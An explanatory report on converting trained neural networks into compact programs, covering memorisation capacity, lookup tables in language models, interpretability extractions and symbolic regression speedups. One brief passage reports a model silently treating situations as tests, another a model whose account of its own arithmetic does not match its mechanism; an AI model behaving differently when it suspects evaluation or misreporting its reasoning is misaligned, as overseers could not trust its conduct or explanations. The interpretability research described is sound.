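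Researchers measure how many bits a network can hold by training it on random facts, whose information content they can calculate exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, about 50 bits per person in total. Networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

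Other experiments have found higher and lower figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels.

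*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) only appears to contradict all of these. Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the layers of the network that memorised it had only 4,617 parameters. Counting only those layers gives over 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. But 99 per cent of the network's parameters were in its embedding table, which had one row of weights for each person or thing in the data. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets.

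The largest open-weight models Li tested have 1.6 trillion parameters. The table shows how much factual knowledge a model of that size could hold at each of these rates.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Knowledge in 1.6 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 160 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | 1 | 200 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 400 GB |
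| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04 to 2.19 | 410 to 440 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 720 GB |

The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3,200 GB at 16 bits each. If the model stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a program that kept all of it could be at most eight times smaller. A real model probably holds less than its capacity, since it also uses weights for grammar and reasoning, and much of its training text contains nothing worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and showed each useful fact 100 times, the network stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. The facts in the 1.6-trillion-parameter model might fit into well under 100 GB, which is still very large for a program.

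Li's results suggest that a network's contents other than facts are easier to compress. He asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 open-weight models, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number of active ones. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, however, so reasoning seems to need fewer parameters than earlier models used for it. But this improvement came from better networks, so it doesn't show that reasoning would also fit into a short program.

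### Large tables and short look-ups

A program of several hundred gigabytes can still be fast. It can store its facts in a hash table, which turns a key, such as a name, into the address of an entry. The program then reads only that entry, however many others the table holds. A large neural network, by contrast, uses billions of weights to process each token.

Since 2026, some language models have contained tables of this sort. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a design called Engram because a network otherwise has to imitate look-up by calculation. In one earlier study, a model needed about six layers to turn the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of the right person.

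Engram takes the last two and last three tokens of the text, after removing differences such as capitalization. Eight hash functions turn each of these short sequences into row numbers, and the model reads those rows, which are lists of numbers learned in training. It then compares the rows with its current representation of the text to calculate a weight between 0 and 1. If the rows don't fit the context, because a phrase has several meanings or two phrases share a row, the weight falls towards 0 and the model mostly ignores them. Otherwise it adds them to its representation. The model reads a fixed number of rows for each token and never scans the table, as *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) states formally, so a larger table needs no more computation.

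The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the chip works on the first layer. Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, and the model produced only 2.8 per cent fewer tokens per second. A network that used those extra parameters in every forward pass would have needed over 13 times as much computation.

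To test whether the table improves results, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In the other, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable blocks, or experts. The table raised the score from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 37.8 to 40.8 on programming problems. On PopQA, which asks about individual facts, the score rose only from 19.2 to 19.4. The table seems to have helped mainly by freeing the early layers for other work. In *Lngram* (2026), a second team reports an overall improvement from Engram in a smaller model, also with the total number of parameters held about constant.

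These gains in quality at equal computation amount to modest savings. The model with the table reached the other model's final training loss (its average error in predicting the next token) after 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, which is 8 per cent less training, but it takes about as much computation to run. Cheng and colleagues also found that its fifth layer most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. If engineers could remove seven of the 30 layers without making the model worse, it would need about 23 per cent less computation, making it about 1.3 times as efficient. But nobody tested a shallower model, and the comparison used the last tokens of names, where a look-up should help most.

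Developers have adopted the idea quickly. DeepSeek included Engram in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and Alibaba uses similar tables in its Qwen models. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the additional computation per token as negligible. The table in Qwen4-Max has 328 billion parameters, according to *Qwen4-Max* (Guyot, 2026). *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) explains that a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has a table of about 41 GB. For each token, the model reads 16 rows totaling 4 kilobytes, or about a ten-millionth of the table.

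Engineers designed Engram's look-up before training began, and training filled the table with numbers that nobody can read as facts, so Engram is not itself a case of conversion. It is also unclear whether the table holds only facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off in a trained model, the score on a trivia test fell to 29 per cent of the original, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. Kellogg calculates from the same experiment that scores on mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning fell by 33 to 64 per cent. Part of that loss may come from the disruption, since the model had never worked without its table.

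The experiments also show that look-up can't replace most of the model's computation. Cheng and colleagues varied how they divided the inactive parameters between the table and the experts. The model did best with 20 to 25 per cent in the table, and much worse as the table's share approached 100 per cent. One reason is that a table needs the right key. The words "Princess of Wales" lead straight to a row, but "the first wife of King Charles III" leads to different rows, and the model must identify her before it can retrieve anything else about her. A converted program with a perfect table of facts would still need the network for that step, unless it had code for getting from any description to the right key.

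## Experiments that turn trained networks into programs

Researchers have turned a few dozen learned skills into short programs, nearly all of them from small networks that do a single job. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped to do the same with language models, which they compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They began with transformers of one or two layers, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Most people in this field want to make networks safer or easier to understand, so they rarely report whether the resulting code runs faster. Usually the only way to estimate a speedup is to count operations.

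### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, so it must have learned some general method.

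The method is trigonometric. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The middle of the network then adds the angles of the two inputs, using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, for each possible answer c, the network calculates

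cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But an answer that comes close for one value of k usually does badly for the others, so adding the five cosines together makes the right answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines. The sum explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores, and using it reduced the loss on unseen pairs to a fifth of its original value.

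A programmer can replace the whole network with one line, `return (a + b) % 113`. Nanda and colleagues were studying how networks learn and did not time anything, so the speedup is inferred from operation counts. The network has about 211,000 weights outside its table of input numbers, and processing its three input tokens takes about 1.3 million operations. Code that follows the cosine method directly takes about 2,300, or about 550 times fewer, since each of the 113 possible answers takes two multiplications and two additions per frequency. The one-line program takes two operations, more than 1,000 times fewer than the cosine code.

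Describing correctly what the weights do is enough to save the factor of 550. Saving the rest also requires recognising that the cosines are a roundabout way of doing ordinary addition. That was easy here because the researchers had chosen the task themselves. An AI examining an unfamiliar part of its own network might find the cosines without realising that they perform addition.

Networks learn modular addition in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism. Some simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. The same line of code replaces all of these networks, and a programmer could have written it without examining any of them.

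### MIPS, from recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for recurrent networks that read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers, the hidden state. Their system, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. It trains larger and larger networks on a task until one gets every test example right, then searches for the smallest network that still does.
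2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, much as one map can be drawn at any angle, and MIPS looks for a tidy set. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the hidden state on many examples. If the recorded states form tight clusters, MIPS gives each cluster a combination of bits or a position on a grid of whole numbers. A look-up table can then describe the network completely, with the next state and the output for every state and input.
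4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and puts them into a Python loop.

For example, in a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, the output digit and the carry. In the program it produced, the next carry is 1 if the old carry and the two current digits add up to more than 1. This is the column addition children learn, but in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than those the network was trained on.

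MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks, each of which required turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into another list. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, solved 30 from examples alone but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Current models write much better code, so this comparison is largely outdated. MIPS's success rate is also somewhat inflated, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

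MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. The programs it missed would differ from the ones it found by little more than a constant, so short programs for these tasks certainly exist. Michaud and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Noise in a network can put a few wrong entries into the look-up table, and then no simple formula fits it, although a person looking at the table might still guess the rule. Other networks represent a quantity on a continuous scale, for example when they track which number has appeared most often, so their hidden states don't form clusters.

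Michaud and colleagues compared accuracy but did not report running times. The networks were tiny, as sixteen tasks needed a hidden state of only one number and the largest needed 81. The programs use fewer operations, but an interpreted Python loop that handles one list at a time might well be slower than a network that processes thousands of lists together.

### Transformers built for extraction

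A transformer's internal numbers are harder to separate into bits and integers, because each one usually contributes to several features at once. Two teams have avoided the problem by restricting the network before training starts.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built a transformer whose internal variables can each take only a few values. Each attention head, a unit that fetches information from elsewhere in the text, reads particular variables and selects a position that matches a learned rule. The choices of variables and rule are probabilities at first and gradually become definite during training. A script can then translate the network into Python, head by head. The code does exactly what the network does, so any loss of accuracy comes from the restrictions on the network. On sequences of up to 8 symbols, or 16 for matching brackets, the programs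 scored at least 98 per cent at reversing, sorting and counting, but only about 76 per cent at listing symbols in order of frequency. Accuracy fell as sequences got longer. The paper did not evaluate the code's speed.

The translated code can be long, because it reproduces everything the network does. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues aimed for shorter programs. Their Discrete Transformer replaces the usual long list of overlapping numbers with a list of separate variables. Each attention head can copy only one value from one position, and each small calculating unit usually takes two variables as input. During training, a "temperature" setting falls from 10 to 0.1, which makes the network's soft choices nearly definite.

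Zhang and colleagues then extract the code in pieces. For each attention head they test two guesses, that it always copies from a fixed distance back, or that it copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each calculating unit they run symbolic regression on its inputs and outputs. Starting from the final answer, they work backwards and replace every variable with its formula. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the result simplifies to

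y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

which is correct for all four combinations.

The programs extracted by Zhang and colleagues were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express. Their programs also had errors below 0.01 on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, where MIPS could not be applied. The worst failure was a simulation of motion in a magnetic field, with 2 per cent accuracy. Binary addition reached 99 per cent, probably because a carry may have to pass through every digit, and a network with a fixed number of layers can pass it only a limited distance. Zhang and colleagues report the programs' length in lines but not their running times.

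Neither team converted an existing network. To use these methods on a language model's skills, a developer would have to train a new, restricted network to learn those skills. Zhang and colleagues write that their design deliberately gives up some expressive power. An AI could still train such a network for one narrow skill at a time, using its own network to generate the training examples.

### Game players as decision trees

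Another way to extract a program is to copy a network's behaviour and ignore its weights. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) did this with networks that play games or control machines. Its method, VIPER, produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

A tree trained only on recordings of the network's play tends to fail when it plays, because one small mistake leads to a position the network never reached, and the tree has no example of what to do there. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each position the tree reached, and adds these moves to the examples for training the next tree. It gives more weight to positions where a wrong move does more harm. For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that got the highest possible score, as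 the network did. For a simplified version of the game, Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses.

The researchers wanted decision trees because they are easy to verify, and didn't compare speeds. A standard Atari-playing network of the period does roughly 19 million operations per move. The tree performs at most 384 tests, about 50,000 times fewer. But the network works from the screen image, while the tree receives seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. If a simple program has to scan all 33,600 pixels to get those numbers, the whole system uses only about 550 times less computation than the network. In Pong, code can find the ball by its colour. A robot with a camera would probably still need a network to process the images, and that network would do most of the computation.

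Other policies lost performance in conversion. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a trained network to guide a search for short programs that could drive in a car-racing simulator. The programs drove slower laps than the network but steered more smoothly and transferred better to new tracks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared several kinds of program on many tasks and found that no kind gave the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. They measured running time as a proxy for how easily a person could follow the program. Before timing the networks, they rewrote them in plain Python too, without the fast matrix libraries that networks normally use, so their results don't show how much running time a converted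 policy would save in practice.

### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent.

All three models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10, for example, represents the last digit. In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers being added together at the last token. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, much as the small network rotates its angles, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

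Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well a helix captures GPT-J's internal activity for a number. They gave the model one sum, inserted the activity for a number from another sum, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. Inserting the real activity raised the score by 8.34. Inserting a helix fitted to that activity raised it by 7.21, about 86 per cent as much. The helix did less well for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a general statistical summary of the same size worked better.

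In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion from the same kind of model. They studied individual neurons, the units in each layer that respond more or less strongly depending on a weighted sum of their inputs. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers are enough for most of the model's performance on a given operation. Each neuron follows a simple rule. For instance, one responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even. Each rule only slightly raises the scores of some candidate answers, but together they usually give the correct answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

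They could assign 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Accuracy started at 95 per cent. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced it by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The part of the model they isolated reproduced 96 per cent of its performance, but this figure is based on the score of the correct answer, and only on problems the model already got right. The model had enough relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong, but they pushed less strongly towards the correct answer.

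The two accounts may well describe the same calculation at different levels, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be taking its input from the circle of period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so a model's own explanation is not a reliable basis for writing the code.

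None of these studies produced a program or measured a speedup. The 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B have about 39 million weights and need about 79 million floating-point operations, 1/200 of the total for a forward pass. Arithmetic's true share is larger, because the neurons also depend on attention heads and earlier layers. Code would save this computation only if engineers could delete the neurons, and many of them have other uses. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation, so more than half also matter for at least one of the other three. They didn't test whether the same neurons are needed for ordinary text.

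### Sparse circuits and the state of the field in December 2026

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with almost all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others, to try to make the models easier to take apart. They then cut each model down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do some simple task in Python code. In the circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, two neurons detect the opening mark and distinguish single from double, and one attention head copies the result to the end of the string. A programmer could write this in two or three lines. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance at predicting text.

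Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, despite their smaller circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors can't easily skip zeros scattered through a matrix. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than any current chatbot has.

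Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, announced that it would work directly on practical safety problems instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team there had long aimed to break models into understandable components and explain how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that new models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

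Both teams were choosing what would be most useful soon, not concluding that reverse engineering can't work. Their decisions are still evidence that human researchers aren't close to converting a large model into a program. The tools that have made progress also don't produce programs. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. This helped them find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. But nobody can run the description in place of the network, and producing it takes many extra forward passes.

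Some researchers have become more optimistic in the past few months. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Neurons in large models can respond strongly in a positive or a negative direction. Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these directions have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the exact figures depend on how strong a response must be to count. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, independently found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases.

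In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong responses with ones predicted from its description, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. That is impressive for a sentence or two of English, but an error of this size in every neuron would probably ruin the model. Predicting the response also takes a whole language model, while computing it directly takes only a few thousand multiplications.

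So AI agents can already do part of the work that *AI 2027* expects of Agent-4, but none of these projects has produced readable code that predicts ordinary text as well as GPT-2 does.

### Whether a bag of heuristics has a short form

If a language model turns out to consist of many small rules, an optimist can argue, as *AI 2027* does, that training failed to find the general method and that an AI could still find it. A sceptic can answer that the skill consists of those rules, and that any program with the same ability would need about as many.

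Llama3-8B does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics that uses thousands of neurons, but the same function fits on one line of code. This supports the optimistic view that a learned skill can be rewritten as a much shorter program. Nikankin and colleagues mention another example, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which also relies on many heuristics. A few dozen lines of ordinary code can list the legal moves without error.

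A network can also look disordered because of the method used to analyse it. When small networks learned to multiply modulo a prime number, researchers looked for the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues had found in a network that adds. They saw nearly all of them at once and concluded that the network was doing something much messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong transform. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis based on these exponents finds only a few frequencies and shows that the network works much like the one that adds. A human or an AI that had stopped at the earlier analysis would have wrongly concluded that the skill could not be written compactly.

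Some of a network's complexity may be noise that a good conversion to code could leave out. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that are useless or even harmful, which probably arise because a network has to send many signals through a channel with few dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens.

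But researchers study addition, Othello and sorting because they already know the right program for each and can check their findings against it. Because these tasks all have short programs, they can't show what share of a language model's skills have one. Nobody knows a short program for recognising sarcasm, so no comparable study of it exists, and that absence isn't evidence for either side.

The new work on neurons gives some idea of what the rest of a model contains, and it mostly supports the sceptic, because a network can be perfectly readable and still have no short description. The neurons Cammarata describes are easy to understand but represent very specific things. One responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the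 password-cracking program John the Ripper. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so describing each one in 20 words would take over 30 million words, not counting any description of how the neurons affect each other.

A long program, like a large table of facts, can still be fast if it uses only a small part of its contents at a time. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron responses in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A program that could identify in advance which 7.8 per cent would matter could skip calculating the rest. The network can't do this as it stands, because it has to calculate a response before it can tell whether the response is weak.

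A rough calculation shows how much time this might save. If the model represents each token by about 2,000 numbers, computing one of these neurons takes about 12,000 operations. The network also calculates about 12 unimportant responses for each important one, so each important response takes about 154,000 operations in total. On a busy B200, a random look-up takes as long as about 9,000 network operations, so the program would match the network's speed if it made 17 look-ups for each important response. If it needed only one, it would be 17 times faster than these blocks of the network, but attention would still take as long as before. To save much more time, the program would have to replace many neurons with a single rule, as it can for addition.

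## Symbolic regression and the speed of short formulas

One way to look for such a rule is symbolic regression, the search for a short formula. It suits skills whose inputs and outputs are numbers, so physicists use it often. Some have timed their formulas against neural networks, which directly measures the saving factor, s.

### Trees, mutation and length

The software stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for mx/r², the top node is division. One branch below it multiplies m by x and the other squares r. Every branch ends in a variable or a constant.

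The most common method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random trees and tests each one on the data. It discards the worst and makes new trees from the rest. A mutation changes one tree at random, for instance by replacing r² with r. Recombination moves a branch from one tree into another, so a formula with the right numerator can get the right denominator from another formula. A separate routine adjusts the constants.

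A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, even if only by fitting chance patterns, so the software keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length. The table shows part of such a list from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The researchers simulated particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them, and trained a network to predict the motion. They then looked for a formula for a number that the network calculates for each pair of particles. In the table, Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two particles, m is the mass of the second, and length is the number of operators, constants and variables.

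| Length | Best formula found | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71Δx / r | 68.3 |
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.2 |
| 10 | −15.6mΔx / r² | 7.93 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55mΔy − 15.5mΔx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |
| 22 | (4.53mΔy − 1.53Δx − 15.0mΔx) / r² − 0.209 | 0.38 |

Going from 14 symbols to 16 reduces the error by 81 per cent, while the next two symbols reduce it by only 10 per cent. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest proportional drop in error per added symbol, which here is the 16-symbol formula. It has the same form as the true force law. Its two constants differ because the network represents the force along a slanted axis.

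### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Symbolic regression could not find such laws in the raw data. When Cranmer and colleagues gave their search program the properties of all six particles in a simulation and asked for the acceleration of one, it settled on an equation that made no physical sense and fitted badly. They therefore worked in two stages:

1. They trained a graph network. For each pair of particles, a small network calculates a list of numbers, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that a particle receives, and a second small network turns the sum into an acceleration.
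2. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the small networks and searched for a formula for each one separately. To build a complete model, they put the formulas in place of the small networks and adjusted the constants again.

This design copies Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a particle from all the others add up. If each message has only two numbers in two dimensions, or three in three dimensions, an accurate network has to use them to represent the force.

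The structure makes the search feasible by dividing the problem. If each of the two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once involves 10^18 combinations, while searching for them separately involves two billion candidates in total. The searches can be separate because the trained network supplies the intermediate values, which the raw data do not contain.

Cranmer and colleagues recovered the force law in all eight of their test cases when the network's messages consisted of two or three numbers. They recovered it in none when the messages had 100 numbers and there was no penalty for using many, although these networks predicted the motion about as well. One penalty that encouraged the network to use fewer numbers led to six successes, and another led to four. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to convert an existing language model, because they show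 that a network can do its job well and still have no part that a short formula fits, unless its designers prepared it before training, as Zhang and colleagues did with their Discrete Transformer.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer, predicting how much extra matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby. Their formula, converted from a neural network, had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of the training data, the network was more accurate than the formula on the clumps it had trained on (an error of 0.063 against 0.081), but the formula was more accurate on the densest ones (0.089 against 0.142). Nobody timed the formula, but the network needs about 600,000 operations for each pair of clumps and the formula a few dozen, so the formula does roughly 10,000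 times less arithmetic.

### Timing a formula for the clumping of matter

The matter power spectrum is a curve that describes how strongly matter clumps at each scale. To find out what kind of universe fits their observations, cosmologists have to calculate this curve for thousands of possible universes. CAMB, a standard program, does so by solving the equations of physics. Many researchers now instead use a neural emulator, a network trained to imitate the physics code.

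*A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum* (Bartlett, Kammerer and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a correction to a formula that two physicists had worked out by hand in 1998. The original formula was already accurate to a few per cent. After about 24 hours on 128 processor cores, the search found a correction with 77 nodes and 37 constants, which reduced the typical error to 0.2 per cent.

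CAMB takes 180 milliseconds to calculate one curve, and BACCO, a neural emulator, takes 6.9. The formula takes 0.85 milliseconds in Python and 0.19 in Fortran, which usually runs faster. Bartlett and colleagues report that the Fortran version is 950 times faster than CAMB and 36 times faster than BACCO. The Python version is about 210 times faster than CAMB and 8 times faster than BACCO. Much of the factor of 36 therefore comes from the programming language, and engineers could perhaps speed up BACCO's code as well.

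The search took about 3,100 core-hours. If each calculation runs on one core, the Fortran formula saves that much computing time only after replacing about 1.6 billion runs of BACCO or about 60 million runs of CAMB. (This leaves out the computing time used to train BACCO.) Such a search may be worthwhile for a curve that a whole field of science needs, but few of a chatbot's skills are so uniform and so heavily used.

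*Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (Bartlett and Pandey, 2025) measured how much formulas sped up a whole analysis of a mock galaxy survey with 25 unknown quantities. The standard method took 72 hours on 128 cores, while a version with formulas took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. That is 60 times faster, but the version with formulas also used different hardware and a different statistical method. A similar version that used CosmoPower, another neural emulator, took 3.5 hours. By this fairer comparison, the formulas made the analysis about three times faster.

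Most of that gain came from outside the network, mainly from two very short formulas, one for distances and one for the growth of structure, which replaced ordinary numerical code. When Bartlett and Pandey replaced only the network, CosmoPower, with their formula for the power spectrum, the analysis ran about 20 per cent faster. Since that formula takes almost no time to compute, Amdahl's law implies that the network had been using only about a sixth of the running time.

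The analysis also needed a formula that works for a wider range of universes and scales, so Bartlett and Pandey ran the search for 47 hours instead of 24. The new correction has 167 nodes instead of 77, and its error is 0.6 per cent instead of 0.2. The earlier formula, though, can be wrong by more than one per cent at scales well outside the range it was fitted to. *Interpretable and physics-informed emulator for the linear matter power spectrum* (2024) reports a considerably simpler formula with an average error of 0.42 per cent, so the search by Bartlett and colleagues probably didn't find the shortest one possible.

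### Formulas on chips for particle physics

The Large Hadron Collider makes protons collide up to 40 million times a second, which produces more data than anyone can store. A system called a trigger has about a microsecond to decide what to keep. It uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular job. To help make that decision, the trigger could use 16 quantities calculated from the detector's signals to work out which of five kinds of particle produced a jet, a narrow spray of other particles.

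*Symbolic Regression on FPGAs for Fast Machine Learning Inference* (Tsoi, Pol and colleagues, 2023) compares formulas for this task with a small network that is right 75 per cent of the time. The network takes 65 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while the fastest formulas take 5 and are over 90 per cent as accurate as the network. The software could not search efficiently for formulas with all sixteen inputs, so it first selected six.

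That network was larger than it had to be. *SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) used comparison networks with about 90 per cent of the weights removed and the rest stored with only 6 bits each. It also used a different method to find formulas, which was to train a network whose units calculate sines, squares and products, and remove connections during training until what remained could be written out as a formula. This method can handle images. In the table, accuracy is relative to the same network before compression. The last row instead shows how well the two digits are separated.

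| Task | Inputs | Compressed network | Formula | Speedup | Relative accuracy, network and formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets, five kinds | 16 | 55 ns | 10 ns | 5.5 | 94.7% and 93.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 4,000 ns | 125 ns | 32 | 86.8% and 85.3% |
| House numbers, 1 or 7 | 3,072 | 5,200 ns | 195 ns | 27 | 94.0% and 94.5% |

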